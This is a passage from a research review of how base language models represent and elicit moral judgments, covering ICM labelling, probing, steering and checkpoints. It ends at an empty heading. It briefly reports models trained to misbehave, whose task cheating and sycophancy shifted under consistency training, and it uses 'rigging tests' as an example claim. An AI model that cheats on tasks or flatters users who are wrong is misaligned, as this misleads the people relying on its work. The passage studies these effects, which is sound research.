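Larger training sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well a fine-tuned BERT detected moral content in Reddit comments. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random moral comment above a random non-moral one, was 0.862 after training on the same kind of data and 0.800 after training on a different kind.

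Sentiment clearly has some influence on moral classifiers. The RoBERTa-large model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained to rank situations by pleasantness gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7, although both describe the same cup. But the emotional tone of the words can't explain everything. If it could, word averaging should have come much closer to RoBERTa-large's 90.4%. Tone also does little to distinguish the near-identical explanations in the justice items.

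Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a broader sense of sentiment. An ordinary sentiment classifier detects a reaction somebody has expressed, while a moral classifier has to predict the reaction people would have to an act. A network that can do this for theft, broken promises and unfair excuses has most of what it needs to predict moral verdicts, even if it has no separate representation of wrongness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separable directions for all five moral foundations in base models, which is some direct evidence that pretraining supplies more than a single general good-or-bad feature.

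A better training set could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers could train a classifier on 100 scenarios in which wrongness and unpleasantness coincide, then test it on cases where they don't, such as a customer who treats her sister to a cheerful lunch with the extra change, or a surgeon who cuts open a frightened child's chest to repair her heart. A classifier that had learned only tone would approve of the lunch and condemn the operation. One that got both right would be using something much closer to a moral concept. The 100 labels could not have taught it to tell wrongness from unpleasantness, because the two always coincided in training.

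## Eliciting moral judgments without human labels

Even 100 labels give a classifier some information about which acts people condemn, but researchers can avoid labels altogether by having a base model judge a set of scenarios and searching for the verdicts that fit together best. The best-known method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, and it raised one base model's accuracy on Norm Bank from barely above chance to at least 81%.

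This is good evidence that the model already had moral knowledge that direct questions did not elicit. It is weaker evidence that the search for coherence elicited that knowledge, and it doesn't show whose values the verdicts reflect.

### The objective and the search

ICM turns every item into a claim that the model labels true or false. It gives a set of labelled claims, D, the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

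P(D) = Σ ln p(label *i* | claim *i*, all other labelled claims)

P(D) is the set's mutual predictability. To compute it, researchers put all but one of the labelled claims in the prompt as solved examples and measure the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

Four claims, adapted from an example in their paper, show how the score works:

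1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Rigging a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than rigging its tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same one:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
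|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row approves of honesty but also of rigging tests, so its labels are poor guides to one another. The second row follows a consistent rule, but one that conflicts with the meaning of "harmless". The last row has the best score despite its two contradictions (the formula counts each pair twice), because the penalty is small compared with the gain in predictability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

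1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given all the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount *d*, keep it with probability exp(−*d*/T).
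5. Lower T and repeat.

This is a form of simulated annealing, in which T starts high and falls. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search would accept a drop of 5 in U about 61% of the time at first, but 2% after 1,000 steps. Accepting some changes that lower U early on helps the search escape poor starting labels. On a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

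### Results on Norm Bank and ETHICS

Alizadeh and his co-authors tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They used 2,024 items from Norm Bank and 1,024 from each ETHICS domain except virtue. A typical Norm Bank claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

ICM labelled at least 81% of the Norm Bank items correctly with every model, and it also beat the zero-shot answers of the corresponding chat models. On ETHICS, accuracy rose as follows from direct questions to ICM, in per cent:

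| Domain | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 | – |
| Duty and justice | about 58 → 80 | – | below 80 → 94 |
| Utilitarianism | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 | 76 → 82 |

These figures are for single items, so they aren't comparable with GPT-3's scores on whole groups. If errors are independent, getting 80% of single items right means getting all four items right in about 41% of groups, which is still far above GPT-3's 15.2% on justice.

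The study attributes the weak results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people. That seems unlikely, because these items only require judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, and GPT-3 scored 73.7% on them. The prompt is a more likely cause, because its example starts with the question of which statement is "more useful" and then has the model judge whether one is "more pleasant".

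Mistral's 96% also needs some caution because the model may have memorised some of the ETHICS labels. The score is higher than that of any encoder trained on about 14,000 commonsense labels, although the test samples differ. Wen and colleagues treat near-chance scores on direct questions as evidence against contamination in their own tests, but if a bad prompt can fail to elicit real knowledge, it can also fail to elicit memorised answers.

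Fine-tuning base models on their own ICM labels brought small further gains and roughly matched fine-tuning on human labels. However, the models fine-tuned on human labels started as chat models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and his co-authors also adapted a test of social bias from the Delphi project. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 claims, such as "poor people have the right to own property". A model fails when it denies a group one of these rights. Base models failed on 11.97% of claims when asked directly, and chat models on 9.85%. With ICM, the failure rate was 4.1%.

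ICM has an advantage here that has little to do with moral knowledge. The expected answer is "true" for 31 of the 38 statements, and the other seven describe abuses such as slavery. In a second version, the statements are about what should be the case, for example that people should not be held in slavery. The expected answer there is always "true", so a model that labelled everything true would never fail. Since ICM favours labels that predict one another, it will tend to give "poor people have the right to own property" and "rich people have the right to own property" the same label. This makes the verdicts fairer across groups, but a search for coherence would also make the answers to many other questions more uniform.

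Some of the failures may not be moral errors either. Nearly a third of the claims concern people from particular countries. A model that denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country could be describing their situation accurately. All the models failed less often on the version with "should", as we would expect if they had read some of the claims without it as descriptions.

### What the gap between direct and elicited accuracy shows

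Llama-3.1-8B judged 65% of commonsense items correctly when asked directly and 86% with ICM, which used no human verdicts and left the weights unchanged. The rules against contradictions can't explain the improvement by themselves, because they don't specify which acts are wrong. Most of the information must therefore have come from pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that, for such methods in general, the supervision is already in the pretrained model.

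Accuracy on direct questions is therefore only a lower bound on what a base model knows. A large gap between direct and elicited accuracy mostly reflects how badly the direct question worked, so it isn't a good measure of hidden moral insight.

Much simpler methods can close most of the gap. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, returned to Wen and colleagues' main datasets, which cover school mathematics, common misconceptions, and which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless. They measured

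share of gap recovered = (method − direct) / (human labels − direct)

where each term is an accuracy and "human labels" means a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. Examples with *random* labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of using correct labels. Random labels carry no information about which response is better, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of question it faced and how to answer. Another method fed the model's own predictions back as examples and removed contradictions between rounds. It recovered 83 to 100%.

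A formatting error also contributed to the gap. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, and Llama models tend to predict a number after a space. Removing it slightly improved direct answers and had a larger benefit for answers given after random examples.

Alizadeh and his co-authors did not test base models with randomly labelled examples or with this kind of feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required ICM. This hardly matters for the question of what pretraining teaches. If a few randomly labelled examples were enough to bring out the knowledge, that would, if anything, be stronger evidence that the models already had it.

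### Replications and the role of coherence

ICM has been hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They had confirmed their settings with the original team. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but identifying the peak requires correct labels. The method is also slow, because every step scores all the labels collected so far.

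They also found that the contradiction rule for the misconceptions data used the answer key. The rule required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of several harder ones. The moral study describes contradictions only in general terms, giving the example of "A better than B" and "B better than A". It isn't clear what counted as a contradiction between single statements about different acts.

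Some evidence suggests that coherence matters. When Wen and colleagues randomly altered ICM's labels, keeping the overall accuracy the same but making the errors less systematic, the labels worked worse as examples. However, a later note on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Anthropic's forum post announcing the method, expresses doubt that mutual predictability contributes much to the method's results. A commenter who had been replicating the project gave more credit to the consistency rules and to words in the prompts such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness".

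### What a coherent set of labels may track

Labels can be highly coherent because they follow something other than morality. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked a base model whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, including the one that feeds predictions back as examples, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The paper didn't test ICM, but ICM's objective gives no obvious protection against the same mistake.

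For moral scenarios, the obvious alternative explanation is that the method detects whether a sentence sounds pleasant. Alizadeh and his co-authors did not control for this. Word averaging scores low on ETHICS, which makes a crude version of this explanation implausible for commonsense morality. A subtler version, such as that the method detects whether the narrator would expect people to be upset, is harder to rule out.

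The method also needs a way to determine which label means "wrong", and in the moral study the prompt's wording provides it. The commonsense prompt asks whether it is true that what the narrator did "was clearly wrong". People therefore still supply the concept's name and direction, although they don't supply any verdicts. The model can use this wording only if pretraining has taught it what "wrong" means, so the dependence on wording doesn't undermine the case for existing knowledge. But it does mean that ICM did not discover morality as the natural way to sort the scenarios. An older method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on the model's activations using only the requirement that a claim and its denial get opposite answers. That requirement doesn't determine which side is true, so Wen and colleagues had to report the better of the two directions.

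ICM can also find only concepts that the model readily associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing. Llama-3.1-70B surely knows what the sun is, so ICM's failure to find a concept doesn't show that the model lacks it. ICM's success on everyday morality suggests that base models can easily apply ordinary ideas of right and wrong once the prompt names them.

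### Several coherent moralities

The same base model can produce different coherent sets of values. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM with the base model Llama-3.1-70B to infer how American political groups and people in 13 countries would answer survey questions. They then gave these inferred answers as examples to the model's instruction-tuned version, which predicted each group's answers to new questions. Accuracy was 81.9% for the political groups, compared with 81.0% when the examples came from real survey answers. For the countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

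Coherence therefore can't determine which values are right, or even which ones the model "really" holds. The moral study's prompts include the phrase "I think this Claim is" without identifying the speaker. A high score on ETHICS or Norm Bank suggests that the implied speaker resembles the mostly North American annotators. The method is less reliable for people the model knows less about. Mahbub and colleagues found no significant gain from ICM for Nigeria at first, but adding four human labels on questions where the model was uncertain raised accuracy by 33 points.

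The most coherent set need not consist of majority opinions either. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while everyone else is split evenly between four other combinations. Mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers. ICM could similarly produce labels that reflect the views of a consistent minority. This risk is small for ETHICS, where nearly everyone agrees about each case, but larger for contested questions. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods assigned similar confidence to partisan political claims and solutions to mathematics problems.

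Making a model agree with itself can even strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to misbehave and then applied seven other methods that reward consistency. These generally reduced cheating on tasks, but they more often increased sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The models had all been fine-tuned, so the experiment is weak evidence about what pretraining teaches, but the same could happen with moral verdicts. If a base model has learned a prejudice that runs consistently through its training text, there is no reason to expect a search for coherent labels to remove it.

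## Moral representations inside the network

Accuracy, correlation and label efficiency measure a model's outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations to see whether it represents right and wrong internally. In much of this work, researchers look for a moral direction, which is a direction in activation space along which approved and disapproved actions separate. Such directions are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the model uses one, or that it represents morality rather than pleasantness or the presence of a particular word.

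### How to find and test a direction

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose that a model represents four acts with these invented activations:

| Act | Activation |
|---|---|
| Returning extra change | (1, 4) |
| Keeping extra change | (−1, 4) |
| Comforting a child | (1, −4) |
| Mocking a child | (−1, −4) |

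The difference-of-means method averages each group, subtracts one average from the other and rescales the result to length 1:

v = (mean of approved acts − mean of disapproved acts) / length of that difference

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so v = (1, 0). Any other activation h then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

score = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

If stealing a bicycle has the activation (−0.7, 1), its score is −0.7.

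Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximises Σ [w · (h − average h)]²

In the example, the sum is 4 for (1, 0) and 64 for (0, 1), so PCA returns (0, 1), which separates money from children. To get a moral direction this way, researchers have to choose examples that differ more in morality than in anything else, and that choice requires human judgment.

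A third method is to train a probe and use its weights as the direction. When the space has more dimensions than there are training examples, a probe can nearly always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

Methods that use labels pick up anything that correlates with the labels. If the second number measured pleasantness, and the approved acts were all at (1, 2) and the disapproved ones at (−1, −2), the difference of means would point along (1, 2). A life-saving operation on a frightened child, at (1, −3), would then score −2.2 and be classified as wrong.

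To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

In the first example, steering with α = 2 moves the act of keeping the change from (−1, 4) to (1, 4), the same point as returning it. Ablation moves both acts to (0, 4), so later layers receive the same input for both. Steering hard enough in any direction may disturb a model, so random directions are an important control. *Rule vs. Consequence*, which studied instruction-tuned models, found that steering along a direction for how a moral question was framed shifted the log-odds of the verdict by 1.7 on average. Steering along two random directions shifted them by 0.8 and 0.6.

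### BERT's moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, used PCA to find a moral direction for BERT. They took 54 verbs, such as "murder", "dream" and "smile", that earlier work had placed at different points between bad and good. They put each verb into ten questions, including "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the ten representations. They used the first principal component, which accounted for about 26% of the variance, as the moral direction. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for about 15% and correlated only moderately, or not at all, with human judgments.

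For the human judgments, 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries answered yes or no to 117 questions. The team rescaled the answers so that 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no. BERT's scores correlated with them at 0.78 in Darmstadt and 0.79 online. Some of the scores were as follows:

| Action | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
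| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction tracks more than the verb, since it scores killing time and killing people far apart. But it scores eating meat almost the same as eating humans, and gives helping old people a barely positive score. It did better on a more demanding test, 966 pairs of similar commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, where it ranked the acceptable scenario higher 84% of the time. It did this without using the ETHICS labels, although choosing within a pair is easier than judging each scenario separately because it requires no cut-off between right and wrong.

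Schramowski and colleagues represented whole sentences with SBERT, a version of BERT that its developers had trained further on pairs of sentences, so these results do not reflect pretraining alone. As with the multilingual encoder XLM-R, this extra training probably made moral information easier to extract without adding much of it.

The team also used the score to remove candidate words as GPT-2 generated text. On prompts that tended to be toxic, this reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%. The score is useful for detecting offensive text, but the filter worked on GPT-2's output from outside, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 or BERT itself relies on such a direction.

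### Foundation vectors in seven base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 newer models: seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. The team built a vector for each of the five moral foundations from about 200 one-sentence vignettes. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Each vector is the average activation for that foundation's vignettes minus the average for vignettes about breaches of convention.

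All the vignettes describe conduct that somebody might object to, so the care vector separates cruel conduct from odd conduct. This makes it different from a moral direction, and a high score doesn't mean that the model disapproves.

The team tested the vectors on Reddit posts that had not been used to build them and that annotators had labelled with a single foundation. They measured separation as the average distance the scores for posts about a foundation would have to move to match the scores for the social-norm baseline, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Separation was significant for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

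That is evidence that pretrained models distinguish the foundations, but the separation is weak. In the weakest cases, a random post about the foundation outscored a random baseline post only slightly more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 66%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the same posts to choose the best layer for each combination. In a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline posts scored higher.

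The vectors may also partly detect topics. The team analyzed them with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the features most similar to the care vector included one for early childhood development and one for safety policy. In the instruction-tuned version, a feature close to the authority vector responded to job titles such as "assistant professor". The vectors are less likely to be detecting negative wording, since the vignettes about loyalty were more positive in tone than those about convention, while those about authority were more negative.

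Post-training had no consistent effect on the separation. The separation rose by 0.35 standard deviations for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The clearest change was in the two Llama models, where the share of layers with the wrong order fell from 33% to 4% in one and from 25% to 3% in the other. Every base model already had these distinctions to some degree, so post-training can't have created them, but in Llama it made them much more stable across layers.

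For the steering test, the models rated items from a questionnaire about moral foundations while the team added or subtracted a vector, at up to 20% of the typical size of an activation. In 68 of 70 cases, the rating for the matching foundation changed almost linearly with steering strength, though some of the changes were small. The slope for the base Llama-3.1-8B was 0.41, so the strongest steering moved its rating by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 points for the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral-7B, the shifts were 0.03 points for the base version and 0.52 for the instruction-tuned one. Among the Qwen models, the base versions were two to four times as responsive as the instruction-tuned ones. Steering at these strengths lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

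A second test pushed the models along a vector from authority to care. Moral psychology gives seven predictions about how this should change their answers to a separate questionnaire about values and a question about political views. All seven held for the three Qwen2.5 base models, six for the two Llama base models, one for the base Qwen3, and none for the base Mistral. The causal evidence is therefore good for some base models and nearly absent for others.

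### The angles between moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the directions for different moral foundations relate to each other in three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. The study covered six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, and trained a probe for each on 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones. Every probe in the 1-billion-parameter model reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, but this figure is rough because the held-out sets had only 8 to 16 examples. Even a probe that classifies all 16 correctly could have a true accuracy of 79%.

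For two directions of length 1, v · w is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the main result, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which corresponds to about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their directions had an average cosine of 0.013. The moral foundations therefore have distinct directions, but these share something that the directions for the non-moral concepts do not.

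It is less clear that what they share is morality. Tense, number and topic have little to do with each other, so we would expect their directions to be unrelated. Six emotions or six kinds of food would be a fairer comparison, because they also share a theme. The study acknowledges that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and that it did not test whether this could account for the shared part.

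The numbers also depend on the method. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 for the probes but 0.41 for differences of means. The average cosine among the six non-moral concepts rose to 0.53, higher than among the moral foundations, when all six were contrasted with one shared set of neutral sentences. PCA on the differences within pairs found no useful directions.

The choice of sentences mattered at least as much. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes and compared them with the originals. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. That is well above the value of about 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate. Still, the low similarity is a good reason not to treat the direction from any one dataset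 as the model's concept of care.

Neither study found the arrangement that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test for the two groups could not have reached the usual 5% threshold because there were too few possible groupings, so its negative result is little evidence against the predicted arrangement.

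### Controls for other norms and for the word "morally"

A model's verdict on theft could come from parts of the network used specifically for moral judgments, or from parts also used to judge rude remarks and ugly murals. It could also depend on parts that respond to the word "morally" in the prompt. Liga and colleagues designed their study to separate these possibilities.

They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, decided which version was better and by what standard. The team kept 227 pairs:

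- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child.
- 107 pairs about other norms: prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. In one, somebody inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip.
- 40 descriptive pairs about good or bad things, with no conduct to judge.

The experiments covered seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They focused on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, the team ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. They then expressed each effect as a share:

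share of a head = |its effect| / Σ |effect of each head|

The ten heads tested in each model were those that, on an earlier set of pairs, most clearly affected moral answers more than neutral ones. If these heads were specifically moral, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. When prompts ended in "is morally", the ratio of the two shares was 1.00, with a 97.5% interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without "morally", it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Choosing new heads on half of the new moral pairs and testing them on the other half did not reveal a distinctively moral set either.

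The heads do affect moral verdicts. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling all ten removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better moral phrase, and 28% for other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

Even "heads for norms" may be too narrow a description. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt did not include "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms, so the team calls them an evaluation circuit. Post-training changed the circuit little. Across all heads, shares of the effect on the earlier moral pairs correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between each base model and its tuned version.

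The team also computed a direction, as a difference of means, from pairs about non-moral norms only. Adding it to the activations raised all 14 models' evaluations of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases. Directions computed from moral pairs and from other normative pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. BERT's moral direction may well be a general evaluative direction of this kind, since two of the ten questions used to compute it, "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it recommended to …?", are not specifically moral.

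Many features that looked moral turned out to track the word "morally". The team used 14 sparse autoencoders to find features that separate moral from neutral prompts. When a descriptive phrase about a harvest or the taste of strawberries ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When the moral phrases lacked the word, activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its usual level. This problem doesn't apply directly to the foundation vectors, because their vignettes did not end in "morally".

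The models could still identify which standard applied. Given five examples and a prompt ending in "is a matter of", every model ranked the annotators' standard first out of five for 81 to 92% of phrases. The models did more than recognise topics. The team wrote 23 sets of pairs in which only the victim differed, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own, and a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case 90% of the time.

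This information had a small effect on verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the team removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the models, the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs fell by 2 to 11%, while preferences in other pairs fell less or not at all.

These results concern short English phrases and verdicts in words like "good" and "wrong". When the models had to choose between two lettered options instead, only about half of them were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets. A different form of judgment may therefore rely on other parts of the network.

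### Moral or general evaluative representations

Decoding shows that a model's activations contain information in a form that a simple classifier can read. In a base model, this is good evidence that the model learned the information in pretraining, provided the classifier also works on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Probes can easily fail this condition. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a probe for how moral questions were framed scored 100% on familiar templates but 59% on 32 new phrasings, where a simple keyword detector scored 75%.

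A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Liga and colleagues could identify the relevant standard with 83% accuracy from the output of their ten heads, but ten random heads worked just as well. The standard can apparently be read from much of the network, including heads that hardly affect the verdict.

Interventions can show that changing part of a network changes its moral verdicts, at least for the prompts tested, but not what that part represents. A direction built from examples of etiquette, prudence and taste also shifts moral verdicts, so successful steering with a direction built from moral examples is not enough to show that the direction represents morality. A change in the probability of "wrong" also doesn't show that the model would act differently.

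The best-supported view is that base models judge morality mostly with general evaluative representations, and separately represent which standard applies. On the evaluative direction, keeping extra change is probably close to telling a lie, but also close to forgetting the tent. This is less specialised than a "moral direction" suggests, but it is still substantial knowledge of morality, because a model that represents an act as bad and as a moral matter has both parts of the judgment that the act is morally wrong. People may judge morality in a similar way. Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate faculty or one use of a general capacity for evaluation.

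Emotional tone is harder to rule out. Cases such as cheerful wrongdoing and frightening but justified acts could test whether a direction tracks tone, just as they would for a classifier. If directions ranked these cases by how pleasant they sound, much of the evidence for moral representations in base models would need another explanation.

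## How moral representations form and survive later training

To study when a moral direction forms and what post-training does to it, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from both the pretraining and post-training of its OLMo models, so anyone can run the same sentences through each one and repeat the same measurement before, during and after post-training. The step 0 checkpoint is a useful control because it has the same architecture but has not been trained.

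### The order in which distinctions appear

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one for every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. By the last of these, the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens, a few per cent of its eventual total. At every checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on each of the 16 layers to tell apart the two sentences in a pair, then tested it on new pairs. There were four sets of pairs:

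| Distinction | Example | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 (%) | Accuracy from vocabulary alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96.0 | 86 |
| Sentiment | Excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 97.6 | 80 |
| Moral meaning from combined words | Lying to protect / humiliate a brother | 5,000 | 76.9 | 63 |
| Syntax | Handed the finished / finished the report | 6,000 | 77.4 | 59 |

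The accuracies in the fourth column are averages over all layers. The last column is for a simple classifier whose only input is which words each sentence contains.

Vocabulary alone could explain the order in the table, from moral words to moral meaning and then to grammar, since the sets that are easiest to separate by vocabulary (last column) come first. The order could also reflect a sequence of development, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The gap between combined moral meaning and syntax is also uncertain. Four ways of dividing the moral pairs into training and test sets gave two onsets at 4,000 steps and two at 7,000, and the syntax figure comes from a single division.

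The pairs in the first row contrast morally loaded conduct with neutral conduct, so 96% accuracy shows that the model distinguishes betraying from greeting, but not that it represents betrayal as wrong. The third set contrasts acceptable with unacceptable conduct, and accuracy there stopped at 77%. This may be because of limits in the model or in the probes, which used activations averaged over the whole sentence and so lost much of the information about word order.

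A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. The third set contains four types of pair, in which the moral difference depends on the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the people's roles. In one pair, somebody gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. On the finished model, the probes averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the vocabulary classifier. In the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 78% at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000, when less than 1% of pretraining was complete.

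The vocabulary classifier is a weak baseline because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated words. A network could transfer what it learned from one to the other just by representing both as unpleasant. The bread example is evidence against this explanation, since "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but makes the gift more admirable. The probes scored at least 80% on every type they were not trained on, including the one about recipients. If most of the recipient pairs resemble the bread example, the pleasantness of the words can't by itself explain the result.

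### Measuring change after accuracy levels off

From about step 4,000, the probes for morally loaded words stayed near 95%, so accuracy could no longer show whether the representation was changing. Two probes can both be right about every sentence even if one of them has many sentences close to its dividing line. Reblitz-Richardson therefore introduced fragility, which measures how much random noise it takes to make a probe fail:

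critical noise = smallest σ for which accuracy on (h + ε) is below 60%

Here h is the activation, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in each component. The noise levels tested ranged from 0.1 to 100. A representation with a low critical noise level is fragile.

When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's activations, average critical noise hardly changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. This gives little sign that the model's moral representation became stronger or weaker after accuracy levelled off, despite the paper's title. Without scaling, the average fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which would suggest that the representation became much more fragile. But the unscaled measure depends on the size of the activations, which in OLMo-2 typically grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of 0.3 is therefore more than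 twice the size of a typical early activation but less than a third of a late one.

Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writing by Charles Darwin. All three copies reached 74 or 75% accuracy, but their fragility differed. The one trained on moral statements was the most fragile, with a critical noise of 1.37 after correction, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. This suggests that repeating moral rules is a poor way to strengthen a moral representation, but the evidence is thin because the 95% interval for its difference from the copy trained on stories was 0.01 to 0.91.

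The directions for different moral foundations also became more similar early in training. In the study of foundation directions, Reblitz-Richardson followed six foundations through the same 37 checkpoints. The average cosine between their directions rose from 0.06 at step 0 to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29. An earlier version of this analysis had shown sudden jumps at multiples of 5,000 steps, but they disappeared once the probes started from a fixed random seed, so small changes between checkpoints can easily be artefacts of the measurement.

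### The moral subspace before and after post-training

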